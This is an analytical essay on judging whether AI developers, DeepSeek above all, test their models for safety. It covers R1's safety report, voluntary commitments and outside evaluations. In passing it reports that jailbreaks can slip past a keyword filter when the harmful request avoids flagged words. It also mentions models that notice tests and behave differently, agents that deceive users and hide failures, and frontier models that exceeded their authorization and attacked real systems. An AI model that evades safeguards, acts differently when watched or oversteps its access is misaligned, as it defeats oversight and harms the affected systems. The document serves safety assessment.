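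The filtered results look good partly because the filter refuses so much. On the public benchmarks, DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal as safe. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to its own questions, the filtered service refused 87.3% of them, gave unsafe answers to 4.3%, and gave safe, relevant answers to only about 8%. In the 50-language test, a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A chatbot that refused every question would have scored 80, well above the unfiltered R1. These scoring rules are defensible because refusing a dangerous request is often right, but they measure how well DeepSeek blocks bad requests more than how well R1 handles them.

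The jailbreak test was probably also easy for the filter. DeepSeek attached each jailbreak to one of its original questions, so the keyword search could still find any sensitive words in the question. A real attacker could describe a bomb without using the word. If no keyword matches, V3 never reviews the dialogue, and the user gets the unfiltered model's response. An AI governance researcher makes a similar criticism in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, calling the safety evaluation very thorough but objecting that all of it is static, while real attackers keep looking for new tricks. The researcher also complains that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

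Despite these weaknesses, the report is credible evidence that DeepSeek tested R1 for content safety. It includes an 85.9% failure rate, which a company trying to impress *Nature* is unlikely to have made up. Outsiders can also run the public benchmarks on the downloaded weights and check whether they get similar scores. They can't repeat the in-house tests exactly, because DeepSeek described its test categories but didn't publish the questions.

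### When the tests took place

A safety report's publication date shows only that the company had run its tests by then. To find the earliest possible date for each test, an assessor can look for the newest thing it required, such as the model that graded the answers or a competitor's model used for comparison. If the company released its own model between these two dates, the assessor can't tell from them whether the test came before the release.

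The clearest date in the safety report is April 2025, when DeepSeek recorded the scores from HELM. The tables also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. DeepSeek therefore finished these comparisons after R1 was public, so they can't show that the company tested R1 before release.

| Part of the report | Earliest possible date | Could it be older than R1's release? |
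|---|---|---|
| Safety training | During R1's development | Yes, it must be |
| Filter with review by V3 | December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 | Possibly |
| R1's own results on tests that GPT-4o graded | November 2024, the date of the GPT-4o version | Possibly |
| Comparisons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No |
| Scores from HELM | After R1's release, recorded in April 2025 | No |

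Some of R1's own results could still be older than the tables they appear in. For example, DeepSeek could have tested R1 in December and added Claude in March. DeepSeek writes that it built the in-house questions to monitor the model's safety, which sounds more like a tool for regular use than one made for a journal. It built the jailbreak and language tests from those questions, so these tests must be newer.

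Two other details make a later date more likely. The same supplement compares R1's mathematics and coding abilities with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the Claude used in the safety tests. If DeepSeek had run both sets of tests at the same time, it would probably have used the same Claude model. DeepSeek also took o1's scores on the ability tests from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. But it reports safety results for o1 on its own 1,120 questions, so it must have found a way to use the model by then. Neither detail rules out an earlier, smaller round of safety tests on R1 alone.

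It is also unclear which version of R1 DeepSeek tested. The company released an updated R1 in May 2025, but the tables give version dates only for the OpenAI models, not for DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek recorded the HELM scores in April, so they must belong to the original model. The in-house tests probably used the original too, because the article is about that model.

The best evidence of safety work before the release comes from R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety reward model, a program that scored the safety of R1's answers during training. To build it, DeepSeek had to decide which answers were unsafe and teach the program to recognize them. This safeguard must have existed before the finished model. DeepSeek probably also ran some content tests before launch because of the Chinese rules on public chatbots, regardless of what it later wrote in *Nature*.

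An assessor can now be nearly certain that DeepSeek tested R1's content safety before September 2025, and that it trained R1 to be safer before January 2025. The claim that it measured R1's safety before release is plausible, but the *Nature* report supports it only slightly.

### The missing dangerous-capability tests

All the tests in the report measure how often R1 gives answers it shouldn't. None of them measures dangerous capabilities. A hurried reader could miss this, because the filter's rules mention weapons and controlled biochemicals, and the in-house categories include cybercrime and violence.

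Some of R1's ability scores elsewhere in the supplement are slightly more relevant to whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. R1 correctly answered 71.5% of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard physics, chemistry and biology questions. People with doctoral-level training and web access got 81.2%. R1 also scored 90.7% on the biology section of another exam. R1 clearly knew a lot of science, but these exams don't test whether it could guide someone through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. DeepSeek presented the scores as evidence of R1's reasoning ability and didn't discuss what they meant for safety.

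The report includes no test of whether R1 gives a novice more help with biological or chemical weapons than a search engine would, or of whether R1 could carry out a cyberattack, conduct AI research by itself or evade human control. DeepSeek also didn't report what R1 could do after somebody retrained it to stop refusing, even though *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training could damage a public model's built-in protections.

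In the same passage, DeepSeek warns that R1's better reasoning makes the dangerous plans it produces more workable. DeepSeek gives no data for this claim about capability. Its staff may have compared such plans from R1 and an older model, or they may have assumed that a more capable model would write better ones. Someone who could ask DeepSeek only one question might reasonably ask how it reached this conclusion.

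This gap matters more than the one in the January preprint because DeepSeek was now writing about safety at length, in an 83-page supplement, after referees had raised the subject. If it had tested R1 for biological risk, it could have said so in one sentence.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that DeepSeek had run dangerous-capability tests on any model by September 2025. If 30% of developers that had run such tests would leave them out of a report like this one, their absence from the report lowers the probability to about 23%. The 30% is a guess, and political caution about frontier risks could justify a higher figure.

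### The report from unnamed sources

In the same month, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. If that is true, DeepSeek either left the results out of the *Nature* supplement or got them too late to include.

The story is hard to assess because it gives so few details. It came from unnamed sources. Chang and Hsiao write that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable and that they could not get a comment from DeepSeek. They describe the evaluation as an assessment of risks to public safety and social stability. That could mean testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. In China, it could also mean checking whether a chatbot might spread rumours or stir up protests, which would be closer to content safety.

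The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, a competitor of DeepSeek, so it had no obvious commercial reason to make DeepSeek look responsible. Its sources might have had one, because DeepSeek was facing criticism abroad over safety, and a story about secret tests would counter some of that criticism without giving critics any results to examine. But people who know about confidential tests usually can't give their names, so anonymity alone is a poor reason to dismiss the sources.

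Suppose such a story is three times as likely to appear about a company that tested and published nothing as about one that never tested. The 23% from the previous calculation then rises to about 48%. If the story is only one and a half times as likely, because newspapers often hear vague claims of this kind, the probability rises to about 31%. Either way, the story is some evidence that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability tests, but not enough to say so confidently.

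It is even weaker evidence for the narrower claim that DeepSeek ran such tests on R1 before releasing it, because the company could have run the evaluation at any time up to September 2025 and on any of its models.

The anonymous source in the LessWrong post's footnote on DeepSeek may be the person who spoke to the newspaper, or someone who had read the article, so the footnote shouldn't count as additional evidence.

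### V4 and the next late report

DeepSeek kept R1's safety results public by adding them to the revised preprint in January 2026. It appears to have been less open about its newer models. V3.2's system card, from December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests, and the Future of Life Institute's staff found no dangerous-capability tests of V4.

So in the first weeks after V4's release, DeepSeek published no more about its frontier risks than it had about R1's. The institute's empty cells concern dangerous capabilities, so they don't show whether DeepSeek has published refusal rates or jailbreak results for V4 like those in *Nature*. An assessor has to look for those in V4's technical report and its appendices.

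DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 about eight months after releasing the model. It released V4 after 11 April 2026, so if the delay is the same, a safety report on V4 would appear in mid-December at the earliest. Until then, the lack of one is only weak evidence that DeepSeek has gone back to publishing nothing. For V3.2, the eight months ended in August 2026, so the lack of a report on that model should count as stronger evidence.

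But the eight-month delay is a single example, and it includes the time peer review took. Scientific American described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told the magazine that without more of this openness it would be very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. If DeepSeek wrote its safety report mainly because referees asked about safety, it may never write one for V4 unless it also submits a V4 paper to a journal.

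## Checking stated policies against conduct

DeepSeek published test results for R1 although it had no published policy committing it to run tests. Readers more often see the opposite case, where a developer publishes a policy and outsiders learn only later, if at all, whether the developer followed it. As with a missing document, an assessor has to ask how often developers that do the promised work publish such a policy, and how often developers that don't do the work publish one too.

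### What a cheap promise is worth

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 test each new flagship model before release for whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and 100 don't. Of those that test, 90 publish a policy promising these tests, as do 60 of those that don't. Of the 150 developers with a policy, 90 run the tests, so learning that a developer has published a policy raises the probability that it tests from 50% to only 60%.

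The figure of 60 is plausible because a policy takes only a few weeks to write, pleases customers and officials, and concerns work that nobody outside the company can see. Some of the 60 companies will also have meant what they wrote but run out of time before a launch.

With the same numbers, a missing policy is stronger evidence than a published one. Only 10 testers and 40 non-testers publish nothing, so a developer without a policy has a 20% probability of testing. A missing policy is the stronger evidence only where nearly everyone publishes, as the large American developers now do, but Chinese companies rarely publish frameworks. If 15 testers and 5 non-testers in China published one, a framework would raise the probability of testing to 75%, making it better evidence than the same document from an American developer. The lack of one would lower the probability only to 47%.

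Some statements are harder to make without doing the work. The table uses invented numbers again and starts from 50%.

| What the developer publishes | Testers that publish it | Non-testers that publish it | Probability of testing if published | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general promise to test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A promise with specific danger thresholds | 60% | 25% | 71% | 35% |
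| Dated results for a named model | 45% | 5% | 90% | 37% |
| The same, with outside testers who report separately | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

A statement that takes more effort or risk to make is better evidence that the developer tests. An assessor can infer less from its absence, because many developers that do test never make such a statement.

A threshold helps because it commits the company to a particular measurement, but it helps much less if managers can ignore it. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Dated results let readers compare the test with the release, as the tables in DeepSeek's R1 report did. Outside testers add most when they don't depend on the company, so the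 institute asked about evaluators' financial and commercial ties in its 2026 survey.

A company's own account of how well it follows its policy is weak evidence that it does. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's safety framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's survey answers. By July 2026, the institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its release decisions. xAI may have changed in between, but its survey answers contained no sign of a coming change.

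California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. That is a small sum for these companies, though a lawsuit could also expose internal records. Because the law also requires large developers to publish a framework, having one is now almost no evidence about a company it covers, but the details in these frameworks are more credible than they were before the law.

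The strongest evidence that a company means its stated policy is a sacrifice it would hardly have made otherwise. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is good evidence that Anthropic meant its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but it has no bearing on whether the company tests for biological risk. It also doesn't show that Anthropic can enforce those limits. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the company's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

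### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

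The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had made the same promises, so a reader could not have predicted a company's score from the fact that it had signed.

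Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had described red-teaming that covered all the risks in the commitments, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored anything and none met more than two of the three indicators.)

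A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without showing it. The 53% is therefore a rate of documented compliance, and reading it as the share of promises kept makes the first mistake about American companies.

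Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

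Every company in the study had signed, so an assessor can't use it to judge how much a signature is worth as evidence. That would take a comparison with similar companies that hadn't signed. One hint is that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected existing practice, and the commitments may have had little effect.

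### System cards that came late

The commitment on public reporting is easier to check than the others because it is a promise to publish. In 2025, several developers with published frameworks released important models without the usual model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

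Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads the White House text. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example. The promise covered GPT-4.1 if "current" meant July 2023, but OpenAI had a reasonable defence if it meant the day GPT-4.1 was released. Google's defence was weaker, since it had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model.

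These gaps don't show that the companies skipped their tests. A late card may contain results from before the release, as DeepSeek's report on R1 did. An assessor should therefore learn how long a developer usually takes to publish before counting a missing card against it, whatever country the developer is from.

### Pledges to pause

Some companies went further than testing in their frameworks and promised to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are far from the danger threshold, but it becomes harder when a model gets close, particularly if competitors carry on.

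Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The July 2026 AI Safety Index, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did.

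Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Readers may discount the reviewers' tone for that reason, but the finding is easier to check because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

How such a revision should change an assessor's view depends on how they had used the policy. Someone who had relied on Anthropic's old policy to predict that it would hold back a dangerous model should now be less confident. Someone who had concluded that Anthropic tests its models from the detailed results it publishes has no reason to change their mind. A company that announces a weaker promise also deserves some credit compared with one that keeps the old text on its website and ignores it.

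In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the institute, the option would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Neither company has to do anything until its rivals agree, so a company that didn't want to stop could make the same statement.

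A safety framework does not guarantee that a developer's tests are safe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These admissions are strong evidence that both companies run such tests and that they failed to contain them.

### The Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave outsiders a document to look for and a deadline for it. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds, and to release details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

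Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at first. A few days before the Paris summit, the British government published a longer list with more Chinese companies, according to MLex (2025). The additions included MiniMax and 01.AI.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. A December 2025 copy of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Six signatories had none: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, which METR listed separately.

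None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while 12 of the 17 others had. Some of the 12 were late too. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a month after the deadline, still listed Nvidia among the companies without one. Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. For MiniMax and 01.AI, an assessor should repeat the search, because METR's check is almost a year old.

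The missing documents matter more here than they usually would because the three companies had promised to publish them. Failing to publish breaks that promise, even if the companies test their models in secret. It is also some evidence about their internal practices, since a company that had already set its thresholds and decided what to do when a model crossed them would need little extra work to publish a summary. But a company can test for biological risk without having agreed on a threshold, so the missing framework is stronger evidence that a company has no finished policy than that it does no testing.

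### The Alliance commitments

The larger Chinese pledge dates from 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the state-linked institute CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do research on frontier safety.

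CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping these promises, including how they had organized their safety teams and which test datasets they used. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The White House never set up similar follow-up for its own commitments, and Wang and colleagues call this omission a key design flaw.

The public learned little from CAICT's efforts. In July 2025, CAICT put short summaries of 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes them as relatively generic, with no detailed insight into what individual companies do. A reader can't tell which of the 43 practices DeepSeek follows. If CAICT holds separate answers from each company, those answers would be much better evidence than the summaries.

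A revised version of the commitments came out the same month under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of research institutions. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted the full text. The comparison below shows why outsiders can check the Seoul promises more easily.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, July 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
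| Deadline | Details of thresholds before the summit in France in early 2025 | None |
| Danger thresholds | Each company publishes the level of risk it finds intolerable | Each company sets "realistic" baselines, with no explicit duty to publish them |
| If the risk is too high | Don't develop or deploy the model | Follow the company's own process for reducing risk |
| Testing | Explain how the company will measure the risks of frontier models | Red-team models before release or update, with a focus on reasoning, decisions and uses such as medicine, finance and law |
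| Publication | A safety framework, and how the company implements its commitments | Safety measures, and models' abilities, limitations and possible risks |

The Chinese promise to test before each release is specific enough that a company could clearly break it, but only its own staff would know. Outsiders can check the promise to disclose safety measures. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, which came out a year after the company signed, mentioned no pre-release safety tests, so a reader could fairly ask how that fits with the promise.

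Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. The evidence for this is mixed. The July text doesn't name any companies. Concordia AI reports that CAICT's website showed five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The reader who objected under Elmgren and colleagues' article claimed that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had no reason to sign yet.

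DeepSeek's absence from the new version's signatories is hardly evidence of anything unless someone asked it to sign again, and it isn't clear that anyone did. A refusal would be telling, because the first five commitments hadn't changed and the new version required little more than the one DeepSeek had already endorsed.

### What Chinese signatories mean by safety

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) took the Alliance commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were coming to agree on safeguards. The China Media Project replied that the two sides use the same words for different things. It argued that when Chinese companies promise "safety", they mean safety as the Chinese state defines it, which puts the regime's political security first.

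Its evidence is the national standard for testing chatbots. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standard, and work on it had begun months before they signed, so those ten would have known what Chinese regulators meant by testing a model for safety. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of extremism.

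The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programs but added government-sponsored ones and remarks about national unity.

This argument is convincing about what the pledge requires. A company could keep its promise to red-team every model by running the content tests that Chinese regulators already expect, without testing whether the model could help someone make weapons. An assessor should therefore give a signature on the Alliance commitments almost no weight as evidence that a company tests for dangerous capabilities.

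It is less convincing about what the people behind the pledge intended. CAICT pointed companies to two American frameworks on frontier risks, and the July version added a promise to assess misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", though it doesn't define either. At the conference where the new version came out, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chatbots' answers about Uyghur culture show that political control shapes Chinese models, but not whether the same companies also test for biological risk.

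American pledges have a milder form of the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found parts of the White House commitments, such as the promise to advance privacy, so vague that they had to invent their own minimum standard for keeping those commitments.

### Why a broken promise is still useful

Published policies are useful even when they mislead, because outsiders could identify most of the failures above only by comparing a company's conduct with something it had published. Critics could show that Anthropic had weakened its pause pledge because both versions were public. METR could list Zhipu as late because Zhipu had agreed to a date. When a company breaks a public promise, its customers, its employees and now the state of California can cite the text against it.

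A developer that makes fewer or vaguer promises will have fewer failures to explain, unless it is required to make specific commitments. A company that gets bad press for crossing its own threshold may well write its next policy without one. The July 2026 index already criticizes some frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds and not making clear who decides. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and they suggest that companies report on their progress six months after signing.

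Counting broken promises favors developers that make few of them. DeepSeek has never published a safety framework or said what would make it stop, so nobody can accuse it of weakening a pledge to pause. Anthropic did publish a framework, and critics caught it retreating from its commitments. An assessor who only counted breaches would rank DeepSeek above Anthropic, even though Anthropic has given outsiders far more to check.

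## What tests of released models show about unpublished work

Outsiders can test a developer's models without seeing its documents. Anyone can ask DeepSeek's chatbot questions, or download the weights and run thousands of questions on their own computers. The answers show how well the safeguards work and, if the questions are hard enough, what the model can do.

Tests of a released model reveal much less about what the company did before release than about the model itself. If a model refuses 490 of 500 questions about dangerous pathogens, its safeguards work on those questions. The tester still doesn't know whether anyone at the company measured how much the model could help once somebody removed the refusals, or who at the company could have stopped the release. Asking the model won't help, because models readily make up answers about their own development.

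### Good results without testing, and bad results despite it

A developer may or may not have tested for a risk, and in either case its model may do well or badly when outsiders test for the same risk.

| | Model does well in outside tests | Model does badly in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tested for the risk | Its staff found a weakness and fixed it before release | Its staff found the weakness, but managers released the model anyway |
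| Developer didn't test | The model learned to refuse from another company's model | Nobody looked for the weakness, so nobody fixed it |

A model can learn to refuse requests through distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. If the original model declines questions about weapons, the copy tends to decline them too, even if its developer never considered the subject. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its models on an industrial scale, according to Merits & Tree. Anthropic is a competitor, and even if its accusation is true, it doesn't show that Qwen's refusals came from Anthropic's models.

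DeepSeek's R1 may be an example of a model that turned out badly despite testing. In its own tests, the company found that jailbreaks worked easily on R1, though perhaps only after releasing it.

Outsiders' tests of a released model give modest evidence of whether its developer tested for a risk. In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 test for a risk and 100 don't, and the models of 70 testers and 40 non-testers do well when outsiders check them. A good result would then raise the probability that a developer had tested for the risk from 50% to 64%, and a bad result would lower it to 33%. For dangerous-capability tests, the two groups' results would probably be more similar, because a company can train a model to refuse without ever measuring what it could do. If the models of 65 testers and 55 non-testers refused well, a good result would raise the probability only to 54%.

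Some patterns of behavior are more informative than an overall score. If a model answers advanced biology questions freely but refuses a narrow set about growing pathogens, that suggests somebody thought about where to draw the line. If a model is good at biology in general but does oddly badly on questions about pathogens, its developer may have deliberately removed that material from the training data. In either case, the developer of a model it was distilled from could have done this work instead.

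Even the measured behavior may be misleading. The International AI Safety Report warns that some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

### CAICT's tests of 15 coding models

The state-linked institute CAICT, which asked Chinese companies to report on their safety pledges, also tests their models. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 open-source models that write code. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai's GLM family, according to ChinAI. CAICT published the full results that November in a 58-page Chinese-language report. A reader who searched only for English documents from the three companies would have missed these results, although ChinAI and *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, have since summarized them in English.

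CAICT asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The models did worst at refusing to write harmful code. *AI Safety in China* reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

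These tests come closer to measuring a dangerous capability than the content tests that Chinese regulators require, because CAICT checked whether the code worked. But an attempt could fail because the model refused or because it wasn't good enough at programming. The 32.7% is therefore probably lower than the rate CAICT would have found if it had first removed the refusals.

Most of the published results are anonymous, so they are hard to use in judging a particular company. Eleven models got a medium or high rating. DeepSeek and Z.ai had only six models in the test between them, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been among the eleven. The totals say less about DeepSeek, because its two models could have been the two worst or among the four best.

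The same report gives another result without naming the developer. A Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had a 200% increase in its rate of harmful output when testers tried to trick it. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT has reasons to be discreet. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and relies on an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part in its tests. Companies might stop cooperating if it published embarrassing results under their names. The poor ratings are more believable because CAICT wants good relations with these companies and had little to gain from exaggerating.

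The ratings are no evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai ran their own tests. All 15 models were open-source, so CAICT could have tested them without the companies' help. If CAICT told a company about a weakness in 2025 and later tests found the same weakness in the company's next models, that would suggest the company wasn't acting on what it learned.

Even specialists can misjudge how much CAICT tests. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. Two had not been updated since January 2024 or earlier. CAICT was still publishing results for the third every quarter, but its update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so Ding concluded that its testing had narrowed. In March 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong and had missed the tests of coding models.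 His first impression was still partly right, because CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models, less than it had originally planned, according to *AI Safety in China*.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original covered content safety, resistance to attacks and application safety. The new version adds tests for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

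The plan is much broader than the testing so far. *AI Safety in China* reports that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. The year's first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse harmful tasks.

CAICT also invited companies to register models for assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. A certificate in a company's name would be better evidence of practice than an anonymous rating, because the company had to ask for the test. An assessor should check what the certificate covers, since the categories range from coding models to smartphone AI features. Companies might also enter only the models they expect to pass.

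In October 2026, Hu Naying, a CAICT official writing for the state news agency Xinhua, reported that CAICT had tried to reproduce recent incidents in which AI models broke into real systems. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorization and attacked real systems. Hu didn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether any were Chinese. According to The Indian Express, Reuters had separately reported that Chinese AI agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and hid failures in tests.

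Hu also wrote that China's methods for evaluating models during development and for measuring dangerous autonomous abilities still need work. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers do not routinely run thorough frontier-risk tests in private. If they did, an institute that works closely with them would probably have better methods to draw on.

Results like these go out of date quickly. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China* described PACEbench, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners used to test whether models can break into simulated computer networks. The seven models they tested completed some simple tasks, but none got past real cyber defenses. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. An assessor who relied on that conclusion a year later would have missed the attacks that Hu described.

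### An American test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that it had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months* explains that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models but was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had earlier called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025.

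The eight-month gap measures general ability, so it is not evidence of whether DeepSeek tested V4 for dangerous capabilities, but it helps show whether DeepSeek should have. If V4 is about as capable as the models that led several companies to strengthen their biological safeguards in 2025, a careful developer would have wanted to test it for biological risk.

DeepSeek released V4 after 11 April, so CAISI took less than three weeks to test it and publish the results. DeepSeek therefore almost certainly had time for some measurement of its own, although a trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory would take far longer.

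CAISI's parent department also administers American export controls on AI chips and promotes American technology abroad. A finding that China's best model is eight months behind suits both purposes. The size of the gap also depends partly on which benchmarks CAISI chose. Because V4's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the tests or try different ones.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

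Most outside tests examine a model once, but Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows many developers over time using the same measures. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracked risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

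The platform's first-quarter report, announced in May 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Its August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

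A developer's risk index can rise because its models become more capable, because their safeguards get weaker, or because a new version of the platform measures risk differently. Only weaker safeguards would reflect badly on the developer's safety work. An assessor should therefore look at safeguard scores separately and compare several models from the same developer. If its models improve steadily on a risk while competitors' scores stay flat, the developer has probably been working on that risk.

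Concordia AI argues for more attention to frontier risks and does safety testing itself, so alarming results help its case. It also works with Chinese officials and researchers, which gives it a reason not to single out Chinese companies. Both interests are reasons to check the underlying scores before repeating a headline, though neither makes the measurements wrong.

The platform is most useful for biological risk, since developers' own documents contain little information about it. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Outside tests can partly fill this gap for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is.

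### Testing the chatbot or the download

A company's chatbot and its downloadable weights can give very different results, even when both have the same model name. DeepSeek found this when it tested R1 with and without the filter it had built for its own service. Someone who tests only the chatbot may think the download is safer than it is, while someone who tests only the weights may conclude that DeepSeek built no safeguards.

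Testing the company's chatbot and a downloaded copy of the model with the same questions shows how much the chatbot's filter changes the answers. The tester should record the date and exact version, because the company can change its chatbot at any time while a downloaded copy stays the same. Tests through another company's website can be harder to interpret, since that company may have added its own filter or compressed the model to save money.

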